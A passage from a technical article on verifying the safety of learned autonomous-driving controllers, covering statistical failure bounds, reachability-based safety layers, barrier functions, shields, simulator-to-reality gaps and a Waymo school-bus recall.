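Importance sampling does this efficiently if it has one bell curve for each *dominating point*, the most likely scenario in its part of the failure region. The rectangles form a jagged edge, whose corners produced 64 dominating points in one example. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, then adjust it so that it never labels a scenario outside the rectangles as safe. This reduced the number of dominating points to two. The bound based on the rectangles alone was up to 100 times looser.

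Learned driving controllers may well violate the monotonicity assumption. That assumption closely resembles rationality, which Li and colleagues found missing or unreliable in most of the driving systems they tested. If a controller brakes for a fast approach but ignores a slow one, the method could declare the slow approach safe without testing it, and the certificate would be invalid.

### Probably approximately correct bounds

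A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) bound allows for two kinds of error. The controller may fail in a small share $\epsilon$ of cases, and the test itself may mislead with a small probability $\beta$. The bound that Weng and colleagues use requires a clean record in

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

runs. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.037\%$, this gives about 8,100 runs, so it is the $3/N$ bound in another form. A stricter confidence level costs little. Showing with 99.9% confidence that $\epsilon$ is below 1% takes 688 runs, against 299 for 95%.

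Weng and colleagues apply the formula to a different claim. They look for a collision-free set of traffic situations that the car, once inside, will almost never leave. To make this testable, they cover the set with small cells and start runs from randomly chosen cell centres. If no run leaves the covered set, the formula limits the share $\epsilon$ of centres from which the car would leave it. An engineer learns where the controller is safe, which a failure rate alone does not show. But $\epsilon$ is a share of cell centres, not of real traffic, and the proof assumes that the controller stays the same throughout. They demonstrated the method on a mobile robot rather than a car.

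### Scenario optimization

*Scenario optimization* deals with settings that an engineer chooses by looking at the test scenarios, which the bounds above do not allow. An engineer might run 8,192 random scenarios and set a warning distance just large enough for all of them. The theorem limits how often a new scenario will need more. If the engineer adjusts $d$ numbers and the problem is convex (roughly, it has no separate valleys in which an optimizer could get stuck), the chance that the violation probability exceeds $\epsilon$ is at most

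$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\,\epsilon^{i}\,(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}.$$

This is the binomial formula for $d-1$ failures. With one adjustable number, the bound for 8,192 scenarios is 0.037%, the same as for a test with no failures. With two, it is 0.058%, the same as for a test with one failure.

The formula also shows why a neural network needs a separate test. The cruise controller has about 4,600 weights. Even if training it were a convex problem, which it isn't, fitting all the weights to 8,192 scenarios would give a bound of about 57%. The same 8,192 scenarios, kept out of training and driven without a crash, would give a bound of 0.037%.

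### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a limit for the next drive's safety score without assuming how the scores are distributed. It only requires the test drives and the next drive to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The next drive is then equally likely to take any place when all the drives are ranked by score. After 999 test drives, the chance that it scores below the tenth-lowest result is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If the tenth-lowest minimum TTC was 1.8 seconds, the next drive has at least a 99% chance of staying at or above 1.8 seconds.

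For the lowest score in 8,192 drives, the method gives a chance of at most 1 in 8,193 (0.012%) that the next drive scores lower. This is a third of the 0.037% from the exact bound because it averages over all the test sets that the tester might have drawn. An unlucky set may leave a higher risk, which the exact bound allows for.

Conformal prediction can also put a margin of error around a forecast. If a network predicts where the car ahead will be in two seconds, and 950 of 999 past errors were 3 metres or less, the next error has at least a 95% chance of being within 3 metres, provided the errors are exchangeable. Errors from consecutive moments of one drive are not exchangeable, since a bad forecast is likely to follow another bad one. Retraining the controller also breaks this condition, because the new controller's drives no longer resemble the old ones.

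### What every bound takes as fixed

All these statements concern one controller with fixed weights in one simulator. More runs tighten the bound, but they can't reveal that the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones.

The base distribution matters just as much, because it determines which scenarios the bound covers. Within the ranges Dagdanov and colleagues state, at least 1.9% of uniformly drawn scenarios end in a crash whatever the controller does, so no controller could achieve 8,192 clean runs. A tester could remove those scenarios first, but the bound would then cover only scenarios in which a crash is avoidable.

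The definition of failure is fixed as well, so a bound on collisions with the car ahead sets no limit on collisions from behind.

Finally, each bound applies only to drives of the length tested. A failure probability of 0.037% per 25-second run amounts to about 5% per hour, if an hour of driving is like 144 separate runs with new starting conditions. Some faults take longer than 25 seconds to develop, so a test that short might miss crashes that Kuutti and colleagues' adversary could cause in its five-minute episodes.

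## Checking each action while the car drives

A safety layer between the controller and the pedals checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to a crash. If the layer can guarantee safety whatever the controller proposes, the guarantee still holds after the controller is retrained. Test runs, which measure how often a controller fails, have to be repeated after each retraining. The guarantee depends on how well the layer predicts the motion of the car and the traffic around it.

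### Reachable sets

The car's *reachable set* at a given time contains every state (position, speed and so on) that it could be in by then. If $f$ describes how the car moves in one time step, $u_k$ is the action at step $k$ and $W$ is the set of possible disturbances, the sets follow one another:

$$R_{k+1} = \{\, f(x, u_k) + w \;:\; x \in R_k,\; w \in W \,\}.$$

If none of these sets overlaps an obstacle, no disturbance in $W$ can cause a collision. The exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so a safety layer uses slightly larger sets that contain them. The layer therefore never accepts a dangerous action, though it may reject some safe ones.

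For example, a car might be travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry 75 metres ahead. Its actual acceleration may differ from the commanded value by up to 0.5 m/s², so a command to brake fully at 4 m/s² produces a deceleration between 3.5 and 4.5 m/s². The controller proposes an action for the next second, and the layer calculates where the car could stop if it braked fully after that second.

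| Action for one second | Speed afterwards | Distance at which the car stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 20.5–21.5 m/s | 66.9–86.8 m | rejected |
| Hold speed | 19.5–20.5 m/s | 62.0–80.3 m | rejected |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 18.5–19.5 m/s | 57.3–74.1 m | accepted |

The layer can also adjust a rejected action instead of discarding it. Here any braking harder than about 0.85 m/s² is enough.

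Each accepted plan ends in a *fallback manoeuvre*, in this case full braking to a stop. One second later the layer checks a new plan. If it can't find a safe one, the car brakes as the previous plan specified. The layer has already checked that braking, so a car that starts with a safe plan always has one.

### The black-box reachability layer

Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, built such a layer for robots whose equations of motion are unknown. The black box here is the vehicle as well as the controller. Their method works as follows:

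1. Before training, drive the robot with random commands in an empty space and record how it moves. They used 500 time steps of data.
2. At each step of a real task, use the controller and a learned model of the surroundings to propose a sequence of actions.
3. Fit a linear approximation to the recorded data around each planned state and use it to compute the next reachable set. Enlarge the set to cover disturbances, errors in the fit and states that lie between the recorded ones.
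4. Test whether any set overlaps an obstacle.
5. If one does, calculate which change to the actions would move it away from the obstacle. Change them in that direction and test again, until the plan is safe or time runs out.
6. Carry out the first action of the safe plan, which must end with the robot stopped. If there is no safe plan, continue the previous one to its stop.

The controller receives a penalty for unsafe proposals, so it can learn to make fewer of them. Errors in the learned model in step 2 don't make the robot unsafe, because the safety check doesn't use that model. The layer also works from the start of training, when the controller's weights are still random.

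Selim and colleagues tested the layer in simulation on a small wheeled robot (a Turtlebot), a four-rotor drone and a six-rotor drone in wind. They compared it with an unprotected controller and three earlier safety methods.

| Safety method | Turtlebot collisions | Turtlebot reached goal | Four-rotor collisions | Four-rotor reached goal | Six-rotor collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 42% | 59% | 54% | 63% |
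| SAILR | 7.3% | 48% | 9.2% | 61% | 14% |
| SECAS | 0% | 53% | 0% | 59% | 7% |
| RTS | 0% | 52% | 0% | 66% | 2% |
| Black-box reachability layer | 0% | 57% | 0% | 76% | 0% |

The new layer was the only method with no collisions on any of the three robots, and it reached the goal most often. But a run ends when the robot reaches its goal, crashes or exceeds a time limit, so the protected Turtlebot must have run out of time in 43% of its runs, against 10% without protection. Much of what the layer did was to turn crashes into failures to arrive. (The figures for the unprotected four-rotor drone add up to 113%, which is impossible if both describe the same runs, so the comparison with the unprotected controllers is only approximate.)

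The method would be harder to apply to cars. The Turtlebot travels at no more than 0.25 m/s and needs six 0.1-second time steps to stop. A car at 30 m/s braking at 4 m/s² needs 75, and uncertainty can build up at each step. The layer already took an average of 50 of the 100 milliseconds available per step on the Turtlebot, and 72 on the six-rotor drone.

### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* $B(x)$ is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and it must increase whenever it equals zero. A car that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, because $B$ can't fall below zero.

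For the car approaching the lorry, a suitable function is the gap $d$ minus the longest possible stopping distance, $B = d - v^2/7$. If the car brakes at $b$ m/s², $B$ changes at a rate of

$$\dot{B} = v\left(\frac{b}{3.5} - 1\right).$$

At 20 m/s, $B$ reaches zero when the gap is 57.1 metres. If the controller brakes at 4 m/s² at that point, $B$ rises by 2.9 metres per second and the car stays safe. If it brakes at 3 m/s², $B$ falls at the same rate and the car enters the unsafe region.

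Nobody can write down such a function by hand for a neural network that steers a car, and it may be impossible to satisfy the condition everywhere. Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, therefore accept an *almost-barrier*, which may break the condition on a small, known part of the boundary. They trained a controller to follow a track, then labelled the states it visited as safe and sampled unsafe states around them. A second neural network learned $B$ from these examples.

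To check the result, they divided the area around the boundary into small cells. In each cell they calculated the lowest rate at which $B$ could change, and they certified the cell if that rate was positive. Boundary states where $B$ was falling became *counterexamples*. The algorithm labelled each one safe or unsafe by a majority vote of its nearest neighbours, added it to the training data and retrained $B$. This cycle corrects only the barrier, whereas the cruise-control study retrained the controller.

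| Simulator | Target speed | Retraining rounds | Share of boundary certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model without tyre slip | 30 m/s | 50 | 99.05% |
| Model with tyre slip | 10 m/s | 440 | 86.4% |
| TORCS racing simulator | 20 m/s | 587 | 91.14% |

In the model with tyre slip, more than half of the first barrier violated the condition, so the counterexamples made a large difference. The uncertified share of the boundary, 8.86% in TORCS, doesn't measure the probability of a crash, because a car might never come near that part of the boundary or might drive straight towards it at every sharp bend.

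The method shows where the uncertified parts are, so Qin and colleagues can use them to build a warning monitor. The monitor works backwards from these parts to find the states from which the car could reach one within 50 time steps on the most sharply curving road. When the car enters one of these states, the monitor alerts a human to take over. The paper illustrates this on one example but gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't test whether a driver would react in time.

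Besides the ability to run the car and read a safety score, the method needs the car's full state at each moment and many samples close to the boundary. These samples are easiest to collect if the tester can restart the simulator from any state, but TORCS allows only a small range of starting states, which made certification much harder. The method also assumes that the car's motion changes smoothly from one state to the next.

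Even the certified parts are not strictly proven safe, because the calculation estimates the car's motion from samples and treats some of the errors as negligible. In the two harder simulators, the barrier uses only the car's distance from the centre of the track and its angle to it. The algorithm fills in speed and other missing quantities from the most similar recorded state, so the certificate could be wrong for a car in the same position at an unusual speed. The tracks had no obstacles or other vehicles. The barrier describes one controller, so a retrained controller needs a new barrier.

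### Shields

A *shield* works out which actions are acceptable in each state before the car drives, using a simplified model of the world. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) define the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ as the probability of a safety violation within the next $h$ steps, assuming the safest possible behaviour after that action:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s', h-1).$$

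The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. If every action exceeds it, the shield allows only the safest one. In one example, a vehicle is 4 metres from an object. If it keeps its speed, it will be 2 metres away after one step and will then hit the object within two more steps even if it brakes. The shield therefore allows only braking.

A low threshold doesn't guarantee a low risk for the whole drive, because the calculation assumes the safest behaviour after each decision. A controller that took a 0.1% risk at each of 100 decisions could have nearly a 10% chance of crashing.

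Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that shields usually take the probabilities in the formula as known, which is seldom realistic. They instead estimate ranges for the probabilities from samples and build the shield for the worst case within those ranges. The shield's guarantee then holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

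Shields have only recently reached realistic driving simulators. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, claims the first use of shielding for collision avoidance in one, including shields that allow for delayed observations. A delay of 0.2 seconds matters because a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres in that time. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) reports 2 collisions in 400 simulated merges in medium traffic, despite a shield. (It gives the rate as 0.05, but 2 in 400 is 0.005.)

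For end-to-end models, the layer usually checks a planned path instead of a single pedal command. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tests the model's proposed paths against a set of rules and calls a separate recovery planner if none passes. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) uses a network to estimate future safety and modifies the plan only when that estimate falls. In one simulated scene, the original controller braked but still hit a vehicle at its side. The edited controller changed course briefly and handed control back after 9.9 seconds.

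*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitors models that write out their reasoning and checks whether the planned path matches the manoeuvre the model described. A path that matches the description can still be dangerous, so this check can only supplement a test for collisions. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), practical end-to-end systems will probably need runtime checks of this kind, because formal verification of these models is far less developed than benchmark testing.

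### What the guarantees assume

The braking example assumes that full braking slows the car by at least 3.5 m/s². On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the car could need 83 metres to stop under the accepted plan, and it would hit the lorry. Selim and colleagues' proof similarly requires a known limit on disturbances and enough recorded data to determine how quickly the robot's response can vary. They found 500 steps sufficient in their experiments but did not prove that this was enough.

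In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the need to know these limits. They measure the model's prediction errors on separate recorded drives and use conformal prediction to decide how large the reachable sets must be. In their experiments, the sets still contained more than 99% of the drives on average after the controller changed. The guarantee becomes probabilistic and requires the recorded drives to be independent samples from the same conditions.

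A layer also needs accurate obstacle positions. If the sensors place the lorry at 75 metres when it is at 70, the layer will accept a plan that may need 74.1 metres. Selim and colleagues assume perfect sensing and stationary obstacles. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) include moving traffic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*. They use safe distances to decide which of up to 11 neural networks may act, but they read the other cars' positions directly from the simulator.

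In moving traffic, a check must assume limits on what other drivers might do. *SanDRA*, which applies reachability analysis to driving decisions proposed by a language model, assumes that other vehicles accelerate at no more than 12 m/s². After 1.6 seconds, such a vehicle could be 15 metres ahead of or behind where it would be at constant speed, and after 3 seconds, 54 metres. A layer that allows for every possibility soon leaves the car nowhere to drive, so *SanDRA*'s guarantee covers only behaviour consistent with its assumed traffic rules.

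Finally, the fallback manoeuvre must itself be safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, so *SanDRA* allows a motorway plan to end by switching to a cruise controller that engineers have proved correct.

### The cost of caution

The more a layer allows for, the more room the car needs. To stop safely if the lead car brakes suddenly, a car must keep a gap of at least

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}} + v\,t_d,$$

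where $b$ and $b_{\text{lead}}$ are the two cars' braking limits and $t_d$ is the reaction time. With both cars at 30 m/s, a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, and braking limits of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 6 for the lead car, the gap is 49.5 metres. If the lead car might brake at 8 m/s², it rises to 68 metres. For cars 5 metres long, that reduces the capacity of a lane from about 2,000 cars an hour to 1,500. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into the larger gap, and each time the car has to slow down to restore it.

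Caution can also leave a car with no acceptable way to continue. In one *SanDRA* test, a car approached a junction with the instruction to "drive faster". The layer rejected the language model's first two proposals, both involving a move into the right-hand lane, because they could lead to a collision. Slowing down in the same lane passed the collision check but failed when the layer also applied German traffic rules. The car was already going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, so it made a fallback stop.

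*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that many shields intervene only when the controller is about to take an unsafe action, and that the replacement action may be safe but perform poorly. Driving slowly makes the problem much easier. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) limits a full-size car to 15 km/h in its initial tests. Braking to a stop from that speed at 4 m/s² takes 2.2 metres.

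A better fallback manoeuvre can let the safety layer intervene in fewer states without lowering the car's speed. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three kinds of layer by the set of states in which each does not override the controller. A car that can only brake has to keep further from danger than one that can also steer back to safety. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the fallback as well as the controller, to enlarge the set of states from which the vehicle can recover. For a simple vehicle model, the learned fallback covered about 98% of the largest possible safe set in the cross-section tested. In a path-following task at 5 m/s, the method had no safety violations and followed the path more closely than any other equally safe method.

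## How well simulated failures predict failures on a real road

A failure rate measured in simulation, or a safety layer that relies on a model of the brakes, applies to a real car only as far as the simulator or model is accurate. A simulator can be wrong about how the car moves, what its sensors measure and what other drivers do.

### Vehicle physics, sensors and other drivers

Errors in vehicle physics are usually the easiest to measure, because engineers can give the real and simulated cars the same command and compare the results. Small errors still matter. If the real brakes achieve 3.6 m/s² instead of the simulated 4 m/s², the car needs another 12.5 metres to stop from 30 m/s.

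Sensor errors are harder to simulate because they depend on details such as the angle of the sun or how strongly a wall reflects. In the 2019 test of OpenPilot, Norden and colleagues found four groups of failures, which differed in weather (direct sunlight or rain) and in the cars' relative speed. Glare and heavy rain made the camera network's estimates of the positions of other cars and lane boundaries uncertain. Whether a real camera would fail in the same situations depends on how realistically the simulator renders glare and rain.

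The simulator's model of other drivers affects how often dangerous situations arise and how they develop. In the Apple team's Waymax tests, simulated cars caused crashes by swerving into the controlled car. The Michigan tests put a real car among virtual ones, which removed the errors in vehicle physics but kept the simulated drivers.

Li and colleagues call it a *false rejection* when a poor test fails a controller that should pass, and a *false acceptance* when it passes a controller that should fail. Simulator errors can cause both.

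### When the base distribution is wrong by a factor of ten

Suppose another car cuts in closely in 100 of every 100,000 real drives, and the controller crashes in 5% of those cut-ins. All other situations together cause one crash per 100,000 drives. The traffic model is accurate except that it makes close cut-ins ten times too rare.

| | Close cut-ins per 100,000 drives | Crashes after cut-ins | Other crashes | All crashes |
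|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 100 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Traffic model | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The estimated crash rate is a quarter of the true one. More runs, or a better algorithm, will narrow the confidence interval around 1.5 without moving it towards 6. Importance sampling can't correct the error either, since its weights $p_0(x)/q(x)$ contain the same wrong $p_0$. In general, if the underestimated behaviour causes a share $s$ of real crashes, then

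$$\frac{\text{estimated rate}}{\text{true rate}} = 1 - 0.9\,s.$$

The estimate is nearly right if the behaviour causes few crashes and ten times too low if it causes all of them.

The error also changes which fault looks most urgent. Cut-ins cause five in six crashes on the road but a third in the model, so engineers relying on the model might work on the other faults first.

One number in this example is still correct. The controller crashes in 5% of close cut-ins however common they are, provided that the model gets the details of each cut-in right. A tester who reports this figure separately can recalculate the total when better traffic data arrive, without running the simulator again. (That doesn't help with behaviour that the model leaves out altogether.)

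### The same cases in simulation and on a track

Researchers can run the same test cases in simulation and with a real car to find out how often the results agree. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) wrote scenarios and safety rules in a formal language, generated test cases from them in simulation, and repeated seven of the cases with a real car on a test track.

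| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 1 (6.7%) | 14 (93.3%) |

The simulator clearly had some predictive value. If it had none, and the 23 runs were independent, the chance of a result at least this favourable would be less than 1%. But the runs were repetitions of only seven cases, so they provide less evidence than 23 separate cases would. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe cases confirmed would be 24% to 91%.

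The one unsafe run among the simulated-safe cases may matter more to a crash-rate estimate than the three false alarms. Suppose a simulator predicts 10 failures in 100,000 ordinary drives, and 62.5% of them, or about 6, are real. If one in 1,000 of the drives it predicts to be safe would also end in a failure, that adds about 100 failures, and the true rate is more than ten times the simulated one. Fifteen track runs are too few to rule this out. One failure in 15 is consistent with any rate from about 0.2% to 32%, and these were selected test cases, not a random sample of traffic.

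Fremont and colleagues also measured the distance between the simulated and real trajectories, which helps to locate a simulator's errors. But a small distance doesn't guarantee the same outcome, because a car that stops 20 centimetres short of a pedestrian follows almost the same path as one that stops 20 centimetres too late and hits them.

### A racing car with a proof of safety

A mathematical proof covers every starting point in a range, so it avoids the problem of untested scenarios, but it still needs a model of the car and its sensors. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tried to prove that a small racing car would not hit the walls of a hallway. The car's only sensor was a lidar, which measures distances along many laser rays. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning turned these distances into steering commands. The throttle was constant, which limited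 the car to about 2.4 m/s.

The verification software had full access to the network. It calculated every position the car could reach within seven seconds from a 20-centimetre-wide starting range, and checked that the car always stayed at least 0.3 metres from the walls. Near a corner, a small change in the car's position can make a ray hit a different wall. The software has to follow each possibility separately, and the number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of rays. It could handle about 40 rays, but a typical scan has 1,081. Analysing the network took only about 10% of the computing time, so a faster way of doing that would not have helped much.

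The researchers trained 12 controllers that used 21 rays, and the software completed the proof for ten of them. In the 2020 conference version, Ivanov and colleagues report that each of the 12 drove the real car ten times in each of two settings. With most of the reflective surfaces covered, the car avoided hitting a wall in 109 of 120 runs. In the unmodified hallway, it did so in only 72 of 120.

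The proofs did not predict which controllers would crash. They were mathematically correct, but they assumed that the lidar always detects the wall. In the real hallway, some rays bounced off shiny surfaces, and the sensor then reported open space. With those surfaces uncovered, one proven controller crashed in all ten runs, while one without a proof was safe in eight. With them covered, the ten proven controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs and the two without proofs in 19 of 20.

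Ivanov and colleagues could reproduce this fault in simulation by deleting five random rays near the corner. They give results for four of the proven controllers, which were trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithms DDPG and TD3. The numbers indicate network size.

| Controller | Safe in simulation with missing rays | Safe runs in the real, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 × 64, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
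| DDPG, 128 × 128, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 × 64, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 × 128, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The corrected simulation separated the weak controllers from the strong ones, although its percentages differ from the real ones. But the researchers added the fault after seeing the crashes, so the table doesn't show that they could have predicted the crashes. They also failed to train a controller that could handle the missing rays. Other methods that retrain on failures may have the same problem, since training won't necessarily fix a failure that a simulation can reproduce.

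### Adding the measured gap to the model

Another approach is to measure how wrong the model is and require the controller to be safe despite the error. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this for a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one:

1. Send the real robot to a random position and give it a random command.
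2. Record where it is one time step later and compare this with the model's prediction.
3. Repeat $N$ times, and call the largest difference $\Lambda$.
4. Add a random disturbance $d_j$ of up to this size to every step of the model, so that $x_{j+1} = \hat f(x_j, u_j) + d_j$ with $\lVert d_j\rVert \le \Lambda$.
5. Test the controller on this disturbed model in random scenarios.

The $3/N$ rule determines how much data is needed. The 600 measurements on the wheeled robot give 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of one-step errors are no larger than $\Lambda$. For the four-legged robot, with 100 measurements, the share is 97%. Both controllers then passed a simulated test designed to show at least 99% success, and completed all their reported hardware tests, 40 on the wheeled robot and 10 on the four-legged one. At 95% confidence, the hardware results alone would still allow failure rates of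 up to 7% for the wheeled robot and 26% for the four-legged one.

These percentages apply to single steps, whereas the simulated tasks lasted up to 200 steps. If each step has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the limit, independently of the others, only 37% of 200-step runs stay within it throughout. Without assuming independence, it would take about 60,000 measurements to guarantee that 99% of whole runs stay within the limit. The measurements would also have to come from the kinds of situations the controller gets into, not just from random positions and commands.

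Random disturbances can also be too easy a test. A car that should brake from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² might have an error of up to 0.5 m/s². If the error changes at random every tenth of a second, it mostly cancels out and typically changes the stopping distance by about 0.6 metres. Worn brakes that are always 0.5 m/s² too weak add 7.1 metres. Both errors are within the measured limit, but random disturbances will almost never produce the second. The reachable sets used in safety layers do allow for it, but they make the car drive more cautiously.

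Testers can measure the gap between simulation and reality in the score for a whole run instead of comparing single steps. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) first finds a lower limit on the robot's performance in simulation, then measures how far the hardware's performance differs. If a simulated car always kept at least 5 metres from other cars, and the real one came at most 2 metres closer, the adjusted limit would be 3 metres. The gap differed between environments, so a gap measured on a dry track may be too small for a wet road.

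A newer method lets the gap vary with the robot's state and command, and accounts for randomness in the simulator. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, tested it on a simulated wheeled robot. A controller from their earlier method, which ignored the randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point, while the new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result suggests, since it gives a probability of about 96% that the *average* path is safe, and some individual runs can hit an obstacle that the average path avoids.

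Collecting the data took 8.7 hours. Covering every position, heading and command at the spacing stated in the paper would take more than two trillion simulated steps, so the actual sample was presumably much smaller. The resulting limit is also very loose, at about 11 centimetres per step for a robot that can move only 1 centimetre in that time. Sangeerth and colleagues measured the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. Despite the paper's title, they used no hardware, and they leave measurements on real systems to future work.

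### Reconstructed scenes and learned traffic

Many driving simulators now reconstruct scenes from recorded drives, sometimes including the camera images, and let a new controller drive through them. Researchers can then pair a real drive with a simulation of the same situation. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to correct the simulator's average error.

Suppose the minimum TTC averages 3.0 seconds in 100 real drives and 3.4 seconds in simulations of the same drives. In 10,000 further simulations of recorded situations, it averages 3.2 seconds. These situations were therefore 0.2 seconds more dangerous than the original 100 by the simulator's measure, and the corrected estimate for real driving is 2.8 seconds. The simulator reads 0.4 seconds too high throughout, but this cancels out. (The full method multiplies the 0.2-second adjustment by a factor calculated from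 the data.)

What matters is the correlation $\rho$ between real and simulated scores. With $n$ pairs and $k$ extra simulations, the variance of the estimate falls to

$$1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

times what the real drives alone would give. With a correlation of 0.9 and plenty of simulations, that is about 19%. In the driving experiment, the correlation was above 0.9, and 138 real samples gave the same precision as 807 would have given without simulation.

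Correlation is a practical measure of realism because it shows whether the simulator gives low scores to drives that were dangerous in reality. However, it describes typical drives, and Luo and colleagues say that rare extremes need separate study. If none of the 138 real drives ends in a crash, the pairs can't show how real and simulated crashes are related. Suppose crashes happen in one drive in 10,000 both in reality and in simulation, and 62.5% of simulated crashes also happen in reality, as in the track test. The correlation between real and simulated crashes is then about 0.625, and estimating the real crash rate to within 10% would still take about 610,000 real drives, compared with a million without the simulator.

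Traffic models that learn from recorded drivers have a similar weakness. The simplest kind, *behaviour cloning*, learns to predict what a human driver would do next. Comparing its average speeds and gaps with recorded traffic reveals little about rare behaviour. If drivers do something dangerous once in 1,000 episodes and the model makes it ten times too rare, the averages barely change. Counting the dangerous episodes directly would reveal the error, since 3,000 recorded episodes should contain about three, ten times as many as the model predicts. For behaviour that occurs once in a million episodes, the same check would need three million recorded episodes. In 2019, Norden and colleagues called the validation of traffic models an open research problem. The 2026 warning by Cornelisse and colleagues about "alien" driving conventions in self-play suggests that it still is.

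### Finding faults and quoting crash rates

Even a poor simulator can be useful for finding candidate failures, because engineers can check each one. In one of the OpenPilot crashes, glare blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly reported high uncertainty about the lead car's position. Its best estimate of that position had shifted too far forward, and the planner used the estimate without allowing enough for the uncertainty, so the car accelerated into the one ahead. Engineers can look for this fault in the code or reproduce it on a track, and it is worth fixing even if the simulated glare is unrealistic or far more common than on real roads.

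Simulated failures need to be checked because a search for the most dangerous scenarios will also find places where the simulator is wrong. If 62.5% of simulated failures would also happen on a real road, a list of 20 contains about 12 or 13 real ones. Retraining on all 20 without checking them would also teach the controller to avoid dangers that don't exist, which may make it more cautious than necessary.

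Comparing two controllers in the same simulator is riskier. Some simulator errors affect both equally and cancel out, but the racing-car controllers reacted very differently to missing lidar rays. A simulator that didn't model missing rays would have hidden that difference.

A crash rate is much harder to predict, because it depends on how often each dangerous situation occurs as well as what happens in it. There was no real crash rate to compare with OpenPilot's simulated rate of one failure in 1,250 miles. The nearest figures were for disengagements, in which a human takes over from the system. Comma AI had claimed one per hour of driving in 2018, but companies define disengagements differently, and most would not have ended in a crash. Norden and colleagues therefore want road tests to confirm what simulations find, though they accept that these tests are slow, expensive and dangerous.

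## What real traffic contains that the tests leave out

Even a simulator that modeled brakes, cameras and traffic perfectly would create only the situations that someone specified. A search algorithm varies a list of quantities, and everything else stays the same in every run. The cruise-control study varied only three speeds and a gap, so no search method could find a flooded street, a closed lane or a police officer directing traffic among its 8,192 scenarios.

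### Conditions that are not on the list

Let $z$ stand for everything about a drive that is not on the list, and $p(z)$ for the controller's failure probability under those conditions. The failure probability in real traffic is the average

$$p = \sum_z P(z)\,p(z),$$

but a test on a dry, open road estimates $p(z)$ for that one value of $z$. Suppose the controller never fails on such a road, but one drive in 10,000 meets a flooded street and half of those drives end in a failure. The true failure probability is then 50 in a million. A million test runs without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of 3 in a million, because the bound covers only dry roads.

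Better traffic data can't correct this estimate afterwards, because no run contained a flood.

To add a condition to a test, engineers need a variable that describes it, a model of how it affects the car and its sensors, and a rule for deciding which outcomes count as failures. Incidents on public roads in 2025 and 2026 show how hard each of these can be to provide. They also show what a test would have had to contain, though not which conditions the companies had simulated beforehand.

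### Passing a stopped school bus

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Some of Waymo's cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on too early. Waymo describes this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a defect report it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator.

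Waymo's software includes features that stop a car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction to a bus or other priority vehicle and drove on to clear the way. The features had not caused this problem before the release.

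The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and an update reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

A test for this fault needs a bus, the times when its lights and stop arm change, and the positions of nearby vehicles that the car might be holding up. The run also has to continue after the car stops, because the controller passes if the run ends at that point.

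Scores based on collisions or TTC would not catch the fault either, since the cars hit nothing. The test needs a separate rule, such as

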